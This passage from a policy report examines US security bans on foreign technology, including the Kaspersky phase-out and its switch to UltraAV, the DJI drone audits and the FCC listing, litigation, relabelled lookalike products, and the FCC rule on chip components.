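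But owners who already had such a product did not have to replace it, according to THE Journal's *Feds Ban Kaspersky Sales, Citing 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024). They were also the people least likely to realize the ban affected them. Somebody who had never heard of Kaspersky could have kept using its scanner after the updates stopped.

DHS has since issued broader orders. In October 2026 it told civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, along with third-party products and services developed using them, as SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports. Agencies may find it difficult to identify the third-party products, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and another company can build one into a product without leaving a contract or invoice for an inspector to find.

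The department also ordered civilian agencies to remove backup and security tools made by the Swiss-based company Acronis. According to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), the order gives agencies 180 days from 31 July 2026 and covers products bought through resellers. One of the published reasons is that the tools have privileged or "root" access, much like Kaspersky's access to the kernel. But most backup software needs such access, so this can't be the whole reason for singling out Acronis.

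### Who kept using Kaspersky

Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' cybersecurity, tried to measure what the ban removed by identifying organizations whose internet addresses contacted Kaspersky's update servers. In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott reported that just over 2,500 American organizations were contacting the servers in mid-2024, nearly seven years after the order to remove the software. They included 230 of the country's largest companies and several federal agencies.

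In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott then looked at connections on 30 November 2024, two months after the updates had to stop. Of the American organizations they had seen using Kaspersky earlier in the year, 58% no longer appeared to use it. About 42%, or more than 1,000 organizations, still appeared to.

Nineteen of those still connecting were government agencies. Any federal agencies among them were probably breaking the rules, but the count may include state and local offices, which the 2017 order did not cover. Private companies that kept the software were not breaking any law.

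Usage fell faster in Germany, by 69%, although Germany had only warned against Kaspersky. The number of organizations connecting worldwide fell 64%, from nearly 22,000 in April to about 8,000, so usage fell less in the country with the strictest ban than it did worldwide.

This does not show that a warning works better than a ban. Germany's cybersecurity agency issued its warning in March 2022, and the organizations Bitsight saw in April 2024 had already ignored it for two years. Something else probably changed their minds, most likely the American ban. The remaining American users may also have been unusually reluctant to switch, since cautious organizations had had seven years of federal restrictions in which to leave.

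The method can overstate or understate Kaspersky use. Umbelino and Olcott acknowledge that some connections may come from security researchers or intelligence gathering. A visitor's laptop on the guest network, or another company's product that contacts Kaspersky's servers, could also make an office look like a customer. A forgotten computer in a storeroom would keep requesting updates that Kaspersky could no longer legally send. The method would also miss employees' laptops at home and any address that Bitsight could not match to an organization. An organization with one old computer counts the same as one with thousands.

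Bitsight sells a service that helps customers find Kaspersky among their suppliers, so it has some interest in publicizing the problem. Nobody seems to have published a later count. The number has probably fallen as organizations replaced old computers, but that is a guess.

### The switch to UltraAV

Kaspersky chose a replacement for most home users. In early September 2024, it agreed to transfer its American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus brand of the American company Pango Group. On Windows computers, Kaspersky's software then installed UltraAV and deleted itself, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Mac and Android users had to set up UltraAV themselves.

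Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why* attributes the usual figure of about one million customers to Pango's president, Neill Feather. SC Media instead reports nearly a million machines. The number of automatic installations is uncertain because one customer can own several machines and only Windows computers switched automatically.

Many people were alarmed to find UltraAV, a program they had not downloaded, on their computers. One user complained that they could not uninstall it, according to heise online's *Kaspersky customers in the USA are automatically switched to UltraAV*. Kaspersky said it had notified customers in advance, but SecurityWeek reported that some could not find any such message and that UltraAV had only hinted at an automatic switch on its website. Pango Group promised "comparable protections" at the same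 price in its *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV*, though UltraAV lacked Kaspersky's protection for webcams and online payments.

The switch demonstrated the power that had worried the Commerce Department. In the weeks when the ban still allowed updates, Kaspersky installed a new program on a very large number of American computers without asking their owners at the time. Its reason was defensible, since customers would otherwise have been left with a virus scanner that would soon be out of date. But the government let Kaspersky choose the replacement for its antivirus software even though it had judged the company too dangerous to keep sending virus signatures.

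Customers could tell that UltraAV did not come from a Russian company. But the ban did not require anyone to examine UltraAV's code, and heise online described the product as largely unknown, whereas Kaspersky had been inviting outsiders to read its source code for years. Two months earlier, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company whose software also runs in the kernel, had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A customer who remembered that would have wanted to know how Pango tested its updates, and could not tell from its American ownership.

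## Drones: security audits of DJI and the US restrictions

Drones are the closest precedent for robots, because a drone also senses its surroundings, moves on its own and takes software updates from its maker. Several security audits since 2019 of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, have been mostly reassuring. The United States restricted DJI's drones anyway, and much of the government's evidence against the company is secret.

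### What the audits examined

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory and the consulting firms Booz Allen Hamilton and FTI Consulting all examined DJI products in 2019 or 2020. The latest audit is *DJI Drone Security Assessment 2026* (2026), by the American security firm OnDefend.

| Tester | Commissioned by | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2019 | Department of Homeland Security | Government Edition of the Mavic Pro and Matrice 600 Pro | No major concern about data leaks |
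| Booz Allen Hamilton, 2020 | PrecisionHawk, a drone services company | The same two drones and the Mavic 2 Enterprise | No evidence of data going to DJI or China |
| FTI Consulting, 2020 | DJI | The offline setting in DJI's Pilot app | No data left the app with the setting on |
| OnDefend, 2025–26 | DJI | Air 3S with the Fly app, and Matrice 4E with the Pilot 2 app | No flaws above low risk |

DJI built the Government Edition of its drones for public agencies, to keep their data from leaving the device. Tests of it are weak evidence about the drones that shops sell. FTI tested an optional setting, so a fire department that leaves it off can't rely on the result.

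OnDefend's audit, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, is harder to dismiss. The firm bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the Matrice from dealers' stock, so DJI had little chance to supply specially prepared samples. McNabb (2026) reports in *DJI Releases Independent Security Assessment as FCC Covered List Debate Continues* that the testers examined hardware, firmware, software and radio signals and found no backdoor and no data leaving the United States. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) calls the audit the only outside assessment of DJI hardware to inspect the chips.

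The audit found ten low-risk flaws. According to Digital Camera World, they included weak encryption settings in the app and login tokens in web addresses, which can end up in server logs.

DJI commissioned OnDefend's audit, and a company can choose which audits to publish. DJI acknowledged in its announcement that OnDefend limited its conclusions to "the window of testing" and recommended continued tests of firmware, updates and chips. In August 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026), an entry in a Croatian catalogue of flaws, listed 16 DJI models that needed a firmware update, including the Air 3S. The flaw may have entered the software after the audit or been trivial, so the entry doesn't prove that OnDefend missed anything. But an owner who relied on the audit and skipped the update would have kept the flaw.

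sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) accepts the tests as legitimate but objects to the way DJI advertises them. Two of the certificates on DJI's website, for example, cover only FlightHub 2, a single cloud service, and none of the drones, apps or firmware. The Romo vacuum, whose flaw exposed about 7,000 homes, was outside the drone audits too.

Researchers not hired by DJI have found more to criticize. In 2020 the French firm Synacktiv reported that DJI's Go 4 app for Android could install updates without going through Google's app store and collected phone identifiers it didn't seem to need. A second firm, GRIMM, confirmed the main findings. An unnamed vendor of defence and public safety technology, possibly a DJI competitor, paid for both studies. DJI said the update feature was meant to stop people from using hacked versions of the app.

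In 2023 a German team from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre described 16 flaws in several DJI models. Some of the flaws could let an attacker run code on the drone. The team also showed that the drones broadcast the pilot's position without encryption. It reported the flaws to DJI before publishing, and the company fixed them.

None of these studies found DJI passing customers' data to the Chinese government. The most worrying finding is probably that the update feature let DJI change the software on a customer's phone without Google's checks.

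### The review that nobody carried out

In the defence law for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, Congress gave the government a year to assess DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker. If no national security agency cleared the two companies, the FCC had to add them to the Covered List by 23 December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025). Digital Camera World reports that the law did not name an agency to do the assessment, so no agency had to start one.

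DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 to ask for the review, but none began one, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). Some of DJI's critics also wanted it, and in July House Republicans urged the Director of National Intelligence to investigate, according to DroneDJ's *Republicans demand urgent review of DJI, Autel drones* (2025).

In its January fact sheet, the FCC refers to "a thorough review" by an interagency body that the White House convened (FCC (2026)). That body issued its finding on 21 December 2025, and the FCC acted on it the next day. But no agency published an audit of a DJI drone before the deadline.

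Congress may reasonably have made exclusion the default if it thought the risk was serious. But the default makes the listing weaker evidence of a security problem, because DJI would have been listed whether its drones had backdoors or no official had examined them. An agency that knew the drones were secure could have said so, and none did, but officials had little to gain by vouching for a Chinese company that Congress distrusted.

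### Two kinds of ban in one listing

On 22 December the FCC added all foreign-produced drones to its Covered List, not just those made by DJI and Autel, as the industry had expected. The listing also covered foreign-produced "critical components" such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. It was the first time the list had included a whole category of product. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the ban does not distinguish between allies and adversaries.

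DJI and Autel also fall under a stricter rule that applies wherever their drones are made. A French drone company could escape the ban by moving production to Texas and buying enough American parts, but DJI could not, and neither could an American company that made drones under a DJI licence. The stricter rule closes the gap that the robot listing leaves open for a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio, but it covers only the two companies and their partners.

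The finding behind the listing is that foreign drones could spy on mass gatherings such as the World Cup, leak data or carry out attacks, and that someone could disable them "at will via software updates", as quoted by the FCC (2025). Another stated concern is that relying on foreign drones weakens the American drone industry, but this has no bearing on whether a drone is safe.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) defends the ban against DJI's challenge, arguing that DJI's equipment meets all three legal criteria for listing. One criterion is that the equipment permits "visibility into any user data" it transmits. But almost any drone with a cloud service, including an American one, meets that criterion. The argument therefore also needs a premise about who controls the company, and that premise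 rests on DJI's location in China.

Checking origin has also proved difficult, because the FCC requires no particular documents to support a maker's certification. In July 2026 the agency began proceedings to revoke two authorizations it had recently granted to Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming American production. This was its first such case against a drone company (FCC (2026)). The case shows that the agency can act on a suspected false claim, though here it did so only after approving the drone.

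### The exemptions and the proposal to go further

The government began to narrow the ban after 16 days:

- On 7 January 2026 it exempted drones and parts on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, which the Pentagon has cleared for its own use, and those that qualify as domestic end products. Both exemptions were to end on 1 January 2027.
- Over the following months it exempted foreign-produced drones with a Conditional Approval, which the Department of War grants after the maker commits to moving production to the United States.
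- On 15 June it exempted toy drones, even those with foreign parts, as Rupprecht Law explains.
- On 21 July it extended the January exemptions to 1 January 2028 and removed the end date for Conditional Approvals.

The toy exemption makes sense if toys can't fly far or record much. The end dates are harder to explain as judgements about security, because they were the same for every drone and did not depend on any test. Since software changes, it would be reasonable for a drone's clearance to expire until it is retested. These dates look more like deadlines for building factories. A commitment to move production also doesn't change the software a drone runs today, though the government does collect information about software and ownership from applicants.

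Although Gates wrote in *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry* that owners of DJI drones could no longer buy new ones, the listing also left existing models on sale. The FCC lets shops keep importing and selling models it authorized earlier, so the ban removed few drones at first and the risk behind it remained.

On 17 July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of certain authorized drones from nine named companies. On 21 July it proposed to do the same for foreign drones from any manufacturer that it classes as "military-grade". The proposed definition includes docking stations and drones that have thermal cameras or lidar, fly in swarms, can spray pesticides, or weigh 55 pounds (25 kg) or more. Owners could keep flying drones they had already bought, and sales to the federal government would continue.

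DroneDeploy's *The FCC's "military-grade" drone proposal* (2026) objects that thermal cameras and lidar are standard for inspecting buildings and mapping land. DroneDeploy sells software to people who do this work, but the objection is correct. The think tank FDD (2026) replies that ordinary uses don't rule out military ones. Its example is DJI's Agras T100, a farm drone that weighs 175 kg at takeoff and can spray up to 40 litres a minute. It notes that Russia has used drones to deliver chemical agents against Ukrainian positions.

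This example shows that a large spraying drone could do terrible damage in the wrong hands. It gives little reason to single out foreign drones, since a terrorist could buy an American sprayer. Origin matters only if the fear is that the maker will take control of the drone from abroad. The categories in the notice describe what a drone can carry, so the agency would need other evidence that a foreign maker is likely to take control of one.

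### What the courts have decided

DJI's longest-running case concerns the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies", which has included DJI since 2022. The listing bars DJI from contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security but does not stop shops from selling its drones.

In September 2025 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the Pentagon had enough evidence to list DJI as a Chinese military company. He cited the use of modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine and called DJI's own ban on military use "irrelevant" (Ha, 2025, *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*). He rejected the claim that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned DJI, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Soldiers would find any cheap, reliable drone useful, so the use of DJI drones in the war is weak evidence about who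 can control a farmer's DJI drone in Iowa.

On 14 August 2026, an appeals court partly reversed the ruling. The opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, upheld the finding that DJI receives help through China's military planning apparatus. A Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI denied receiving any help through this status, but the court gave no weight to its lawyers' unsupported statement.

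DJI was one of 1,636 such centres. It argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status but the Pentagon had not listed them. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That is sensible, because otherwise the Pentagon could hardly ever list a company. But it means a buyer can't tell from the listing whether DJI has closer ties to the Chinese state than its competitors.

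DJI won on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that the company "contributes" to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out all of that section except the heading in the public version of its report. Friedman had relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the report and from the government's lawyers. The appeals court ruled that judges must assess an agency's own reasons, and sent the question back to the lower court, which may now read the classified version.

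DJI remains on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon listed it again in June 2026, citing additional reasons that include links to China's industry ministry and its armed police. The appeals court did not decide whether those reasons were true. Courts sometimes rule against the Pentagon on such evidence. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that another judge barred the Pentagon in August from listing the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec because the Pentagon lacked evidence.

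DJI is fighting the FCC listing separately. In January 2026 it asked the agency to reconsider, and in February it petitioned a federal appeals court in California, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the Constitution (DJI, 2026). The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and DJI opposed that request on 15 April. Companies normally have to ask the full Commission to review a decision by FCC staff before they can go to court.

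The FCC has at least looked at DJI's technical evidence. After a meeting with DJI in May, FCC lawyers asked for the OnDefend report, and the agency invited public comments on it until 28 August, according to its *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026). DJI's request for reconsideration was therefore still open late in the summer.

### What a secret finding can tell the public

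In April 2026, the Pentagon urged the FCC to reject DJI's petition. It relied on classified and unclassified intelligence and referred to a classified annex it had sent to Congress that month (McNabb, 2026, *Pentagon Filing Opposes DJI Petition, Citing National Security Risks and Classified Information*). The annex might describe a backdoor that every private auditor missed, or it might only analyse Chinese law and DJI's subsidies. Only a backdoor would contradict OnDefend's results, but a police chief choosing a drone can't tell which the annex contains.

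When a finding is secret, the public can't check the evidence and has to trust the agency. That can be reasonable, because the agencies have skills and sources that OnDefend lacks, and publishing what they know about a backdoor could reveal how they found it. How much to trust them depends partly on whether they would have reached a different conclusion if the drones had been safe. There is some doubt about that, because the government also wants to build up an American drone industry and the law required the listing unless an agency objected.

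The Pentagon's record on DJI is also mixed. A summary of one of its analyses, which became public in 2021, recommended two Government Edition drones for government use. The Pentagon then said that the release was unauthorized and that it still considered DJI a potential threat.

Another government study, a classified analysis of Chinese drones by Sandia National Laboratories, might settle more. In June 2024 two House committee chairs asked the government to declassify it. In their letter, *Request to Declassify Information on National Security Risks of Chinese-Made Drones* (2024), they said they understood that the analysis did not reveal sensitive intelligence sources or methods. Both chairs considered the drones a threat, so they presumably expected the findings to help their case. If they were right about the sources and methods, the government had little reason to keep the study secret.

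Some checks on secret evidence don't require full publication. A judge can read it in private, as may now happen in the Pentagon case, and the appeals court left open whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access. DroneXL (2026) reports that Autel cites a 2014 ruling that a company in a national security review must at least be allowed to see the unclassified evidence against it. If a judge read the file and upheld the finding, the public would have a second opinion from someone who isn't trying to promote a drone industry. But the Pentagon case is about whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry, so even a government victory would not show that the drones spy on their owners.

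Britain published far more about Huawei than the United States has about DJI. Its oversight board described Huawei's failings every year without giving hackers flaws to exploit, so phone companies could weigh the findings for themselves. American drone buyers have mostly had warnings. In 2024, for example, CISA and the FBI warned that software updates might add ways to collect data without the user's knowledge, according to California Insider. The warning is accurate, but it applies to any drone that takes updates.

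### What replacing DJI costs its users

The Epoch Times reports DJI's claim that more than 80% of the approximately 1,800 state and local police and emergency agencies with drone programmes use its products. DJI has an interest in appearing indispensable, but other data also suggest that its drones are widely used. Gates cites figures from Dedrone, a company that sells drone detection systems, in which DJI made 83% of the drones detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025.

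The best-known figures on replacing Chinese drones come from an earlier round of restrictions. In a leaked memo, the Interior Department, which had grounded its Chinese drones, estimated that the models on the Pentagon's first approved list cost 8 to 14 times as much and would cut the fleet's sensor capabilities by 95%. The department's aviation staff wanted their old drones back, which may have biased the estimate, and the list had only five models. American drones have probably improved since then, so the figures better describe a hasty switch at that time than a switch made today.

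Florida offers a more direct test, because it barred state and local agencies from using DJI drones in 2023 and set aside $25 million for replacements. An Orlando police sergeant told legislators that the department's approved drones had failed five times in about 18 months, while its DJI drones had not failed once in several years. The testimony comes from one department that opposed the rule and doesn't include the number of flights, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Florida could have produced much better evidence by recording every agency's flights, failures and costs before and after the switch.

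In a July fact sheet, the FCC points to benefits for manufacturers, counting more than $4 billion of investment in American drone companies and related businesses since the listing. The figure comes from the agency that imposed the ban, and the FCC doesn't estimate how much would have been invested anyway, given that the Pentagon was also buying more drones. Even if the ban produced all of it, police and farmers would benefit only once the new factories made drones they could afford. Lisa Ellman, who runs the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, supports moving away from Chinese parts but told a legal conference that American companies need time to compete with DJI on price.

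Officials increasingly defend the restrictions as preparation for war. Travis Metz, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has argued that in a war "those adversaries would not sell us the parts" for the millions of drones the country would need. A security audit of DJI can't resolve this concern, because even a perfectly secure drone would be unavailable if China stopped selling it. But the argument concerns the military's future supply, while a fire department that gives up its thermal drones bears the cost now. Congress could shift that cost to the federal budget by funding replacements, as it did for small phone companies with Huawei equipment.

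## Relabelled products and substituted parts

The third premise of the case for bans is that a ban removes the excluded devices and their parts. The exemption for older models weakens this premise, because shops can keep selling DJI drones that the FCC approved before December 2025. Those drones carry DJI's name, so a police department that wants to avoid them can do so. But other products containing DJI technology have reached American buyers under unfamiliar names, and Huawei chips have turned up in products from unrestricted companies.

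A restricted product or part can get past a ban in four ways:

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A company sells a restricted maker's device, unchanged or nearly so, under another name | The SkyRover X1, which closely resembles DJI's Mini 4 Pro |
| Licensed production | Another company builds the restricted maker's design somewhere else | Anzu's Raptor, a DJI design from a factory in Malaysia |
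| False claim of domestic production | The seller tells the regulator that a foreign device is American | Odyssey Robot's drone |
| Component substitution | A restricted maker's part goes into someone else's product | A dashboard camera with a Huawei chip |

Licensing a product or using a restricted company's parts does not necessarily involve a lie, as a false claim about a product's origin does. A licence can be public, and until recently American rules mostly let a company that was not itself restricted put a Huawei chip in its product, much as Check Point could put Kaspersky's scanner in ZoneAlarm.

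### DJI designs under other names

DJI lookalikes were on sale well before the FCC listed foreign drones. Federal agencies and some states had already restricted DJI, and tariffs later raised its prices, so there was a market for DJI drones sold under other names.

Two early sellers were Cogito Tech, a Hong Kong company that sold its Specta drones through Amazon, and Anzu Robotics, an American company. Members of the House committee on China accused both of being fronts for DJI, according to Daleo's *Chinese Drone Clones Accused of Skating U.S. Federal Bans*. Apart from its green paint, Anzu's Raptor T looks like DJI's Mavic 3, and investigations by drone experts and lawmakers suggested the two share much of their hardware and firmware. Anzu has openly described the Raptor as licensed DJI technology but says the company operates independently. The lawmakers demanded details of Anzu's contracts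 and financial ties with DJI.

Anzu's independence from DJI matters more to a buyer than the Raptor's resemblance to the Mavic. If Anzu runs its own servers and decides which updates its customers receive, DJI has no direct way to change a Raptor after sale, though flaws in DJI's original code would remain. If the updates come straight from DJI, a Raptor gives DJI the same access as a Mavic. A licensed copy can therefore be safer than a relabelled one, even if the two drones are identical when they leave the factory.

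More names appeared in 2025. SZ Knowact sold the SkyRover X1, and Fikaxo offered a drone whose listing later moved to the website of another company, Spatial Hover. Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing*, a law firm's summary, lists farm drones from Lyno Dynamics and Skyhigh Tech alongside the camera drones.

In October 2025 Xtra launched three handheld cameras that closely resemble DJI's Osmo models, according to Newsshooter's *The Xtra Muse 2 Pro is coming to US shelves this summer* (2026). The listing of foreign drones doesn't cover handheld cameras, but the stricter rule for DJI and Autel does, because it applies to their communications and video surveillance equipment in general. In June 2026 the Xtra Muse cost $379 on Amazon, while tariffs had helped push its DJI equivalent to about $800. That price gap gave Xtra a reason to exist even without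 a ban, so some of what looks like evasion of a security rule may be tariff evasion.

### How researchers matched the devices

Konrad Iturbe, a software developer and security researcher, found many of the lookalikes by scanning FCC filings for the frequencies used by OcuSync, according to a report from The Verge that Techyes reposted. OcuSync is the radio system DJI developed to send video from its drones to the pilot. Anyone who wants to sell a radio device in the United States has to file test results with the FCC, and these show which frequencies it uses. A drone's radio is harder to disguise than its paint or logo because a different radio would have to be designed and tested.

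DroneXL (2026) describes these scans as providing "forensic certainty", which is too strong. A match is good evidence that the drone contains DJI's radio technology. It can't show who owns the company selling the drone or whether DJI arranged the sale, because a drone whose maker openly licenses DJI's technology could match too.

Other evidence fills part of that gap. In the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026), its case against the sellers, the agency collected several kinds:

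- A March 2024 teardown of Cogito's Specta Air found internal parts strikingly similar to those of DJI's Air 3. A later article described accessories that worked with both.
- The Verge's reporting indicated that Xtra had copied code from DJI's devices into its own.
- Lyno Dynamics, Spatial Hover and Skyhigh Tech had left the name or branding of a company under the stricter rule, evidently DJI, in documents they sent to the FCC. Some of it was on drawings of antennas.
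- Labels in the companies' own filings read "Made in China" or "Made in Malaysia".

The forgotten branding and the labels are the most convincing evidence because they came from the companies themselves. Some of the FCC's other evidence is weak for a federal agency. It cites Facebook videos, YouTube reviews and a Reddit comment saying that Skyhigh's farm drone uses DJI parts but that other companies handle its software and maintenance. If the commenter is right, the drone is closer to Anzu's arrangement than to a simple relabelling. The FCC could have bought one of each product and had a laboratory open it.

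Xtra describes itself as an independent start-up registered in Delaware, according to RedShark News' *Is DJI Dodging US Tariffs With the Xtra Brand?*. The Verge asked DJI about the SkyRover drone in July 2025 and the Xtra cameras that October, and DJI would not deny that either was a relabelled DJI product. A company whose designs had been copied without permission would normally say so, and probably sue. DJI is therefore probably cooperating, though this doesn't show whether it owns these companies, licenses its designs to them or just sells them hardware.

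On GitHub's *DJI front companies* page, Iturbe calls the sellers shell companies that DJI covertly uses to try to get around the ban. It is well established that several of the products share technology with DJI's, but DJI's control of the sellers is still an allegation. The FCC may not have to prove that control, because the stricter rule also covers any partner with a licensing or technology-sharing agreement with DJI. Many of the drones are also foreign-made, which is enough to put them on the Covered List whoever designed them.

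### Fines for silence and a proposed sales ban

On 10 July 2026 the FCC proposed fining eight companies $25,000 each: Cogito, Fikaxo, Lyno Dynamics, Skyhigh Tech, Spatial Hover, SZ Knowact, WaveGo and Xtra. The proposed fines were for ignoring the agency's letters, which it had sent to Xtra on 30 March and to the other seven on 8 May. The FCC did not decide whether the companies' products broke its rules.

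DroneXL's account of the Cogito case shows how hard it can be to question such a company. The FCC wrote twice to the two American agents that Cogito had named in its filings and received no answer by either deadline. The email and the certified letter to one agent came back undeliverable.

The FCC's normal fine for failing to respond is $4,000. The agency raised it to $25,000 because it considered the silence "egregious, intentional, and continuous", though the law allowed up to $188,491 for each failure to respond. The higher fine equals the price of 66 Xtra Muse cameras on Amazon, so it alone would hardly deter a successful seller. On the same day, the FCC put the eight companies' grantee codes on hold. These codes identify companies in FCC authorizations, so a hold should keep a company from getting new authorizations, which probably hurts more than the fine.

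A week later the FCC proposed to bar imports and sales of products from the same eight companies and from XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones. People who already owned the products would be able to keep using them. The FCC described its conclusions as tentative and asked the public for specific evidence. A second FCC notice, *Comment Sought on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026), set a comment deadline of 23 September. The agency does not appear to have made a final decision by early December or announced that any of the eight had paid.

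Unlike the lookalikes, XAG sells its own drones under its own name. The FCC included it because it manufactures in China. XAG asked the agency for another 60 days to answer two questions because Chinese export controls might apply to the information, and it wanted the Ministry of Commerce in Beijing to say whether it could answer. The FCC replied that a foreign government's objection doesn't excuse a company from responding. American companies also have to obey export controls, and the questions may have been about ordinary technical data. Still, XAG told an American regulator that it might need Beijing's permission to answer. Supporters of bans argue from this kind of dependence, and the episode supports their case better than any relabelled camera does.

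### Odyssey Robot's claim of American production

While the other companies mostly relied on approvals from before the ban, Odyssey Robot sought approval for a drone and its controller afterward by declaring them American. It incorporated in Delaware in January 2025 and registered in California that December, 11 days before the FCC listed foreign drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown*. In early 2026 it certified that it had designed and manufactured the drone in California and that eTak Worldwide had assembled it in Texas.

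Almost any check would have raised doubts. Techdirt's *Trump FCC Hilariously Bungles Chinese ‘Drone Ban’* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes The Verge's finding that the Pasadena address was a coworking space whose rules prohibit manufacturing. It also describes eTak as a company that dismantles and recycles electronic waste. The FCC (2026) noted in July that the test reports Odyssey submitted came from a laboratory in Shenzhen. That is an odd choice for a drone from California and Texas, but it proves nothing by itself because American companies do use Chinese laboratories.

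The FCC approved the equipment anyway. Iturbe published a report on the company on 5 June, and five days later the agency sent Odyssey a letter of inquiry. It also questioned eTak, which denied having any connection with Odyssey or doing any assembly for it. On 21 July the FCC gave Odyssey ten days to explain why it should keep its authorizations. Odyssey didn't respond, and the agency concluded that the drone and controller were foreign-produced and should never have received approval, according to DroneLife (2026).

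This is the only DJI-related case in which the FCC has reached a final conclusion about the equipment, and that conclusion depended on where the drone came from. Iturbe claims that Odyssey is a DJI front, but the FCC has not said so itself, as DroneDJ's *FCC moves to revoke approvals from alleged DJI-linked drone maker* (2026) points out.

This case both supports and weakens the first premise of the argument for bans, that a regulator can check origin. One question to one Texas company was enough to show that the claim was false. But nobody at the FCC asked that question until an outsider had done the research, and a more careful fraudster would have named an assembler that was willing to lie.

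### Hikvision and Dahua cameras under other brands

Relabelling security cameras is an ordinary business practice. Hikvision and Dahua have long made cameras that other companies sell under their own brands. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, has compiled directories with dozens of these brands. The directories can't show how many relabelled cameras are in use, because a brand may sell few or many of them and may also buy cameras from unrelated makers. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

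The 2018 law that keeps Hikvision and Dahua equipment out of federal agencies applies even when a camera is sold under another brand, so an agency can break it without knowing. Sellers can also lie about where equipment was made. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment as American-made to the American military and other buyers.

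Relabelling also makes security flaws harder to fix, even where espionage is not a concern. A relabelled camera generally runs the original maker's firmware, with the same flaws. An owner who reads a warning about Hikvision cameras will not think to update one sold under another name, and the company on the label may be slow to pass on the fix. DroneXL (2026) reports that researchers spent years pointing to built-in passwords and insecure updates in older equipment that remained on sale after the FCC stopped approving new models in 2022.

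The FCC's rule for these cameras depends on their use. It covers Hikvision and Dahua equipment for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other national security purposes, but not, in principle, a camera over a shop door. In 2024 a federal appeals court found the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure" "unjustifiably broad", and the FCC adopted a new one in July 2026. A rule based on use is hard to enforce even when the cameras are correctly labelled, because the maker doesn't know where a retailer's customers will install them. When the cameras are sold under another company's name, the installer may not know that they are subject to a rule.

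In October 2025 the FCC made relabelling harder to justify legally by clarifying what "produced by" means (FCC, 2025). It now considers all the circumstances, so a company that designed or developed much of a product can count as its producer even if another company's name is on it. The change helps in a dispute over a known product, but the agency still has to identify which products to dispute.

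### From radio modules to chips

A regulator that can recognize a relabelled device may still miss a restricted part inside a correctly labelled one. The FCC first proposed to address such parts in 2021. Until recently, it could approve another company's router containing a Huawei processor, even though it could not legally approve a Huawei router.

The October 2025 order dealt with one kind of part, the modular transmitter. This is a ready-made radio that manufacturers build into products, such as the cellular module that connects a robot lawnmower to the phone network. Since 26 December 2025 the FCC has refused to authorize any device with a module from a company whose modules are on the Covered List.

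In July 2026 the FCC extended this to every "logic-bearing hardware component", starting on 13 October. The FCC rejects a device containing such a part from a listed company if it would have to reject the same device made by that company. It would reject a Huawei router, so it now rejects any company's router with a Huawei processor. A Huawei chip is still allowed in types of product that the list doesn't cover when Huawei makes them.

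A part is "logic-bearing" if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second, or uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC adapted this from its existing definition of a digital device. Nearly every chip qualifies, while screws, cables, simple resistors and plastic cases do not. The think tank FDD wanted to ban every part from a listed company, but the FCC replied that nails, paint and glue pose no particular risk.

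The FCC's technical argument is that malicious logic in a chip can lie dormant for years, that antivirus programs aren't designed to find it, and that no patch may be able to remove it. Chris McGuire, who commented on the proposal, went further, arguing that a Huawei chip inside a device poses the same risk as a Huawei device. This overstates the risk for many chips. Huawei would control updates to its own router, but it usually wouldn't control updates to another company's router that contained a Huawei chip, or know who had bought that router. To use a hidden function, it would need to get a signal to the chip through software it didn't write. The comparison is more accurate for cellular modules, which run their own software and have their own connection to the network. The FCC acknowledged that the danger depends on the component's role in the device.

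### Why a part's country is not enough

The component rule applies to companies on the Covered List and their subsidiaries and affiliates, not to Chinese parts in general. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, scholars at the Hudson Institute, had proposed banning logic-bearing parts from any company under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The FCC declined, citing a lack of evidence in the comments and "enormous practical challenges", but left the question open. A device can contain hundreds of chips, and under such a ban its maker would have to establish who ultimately controls the supplier of each one.

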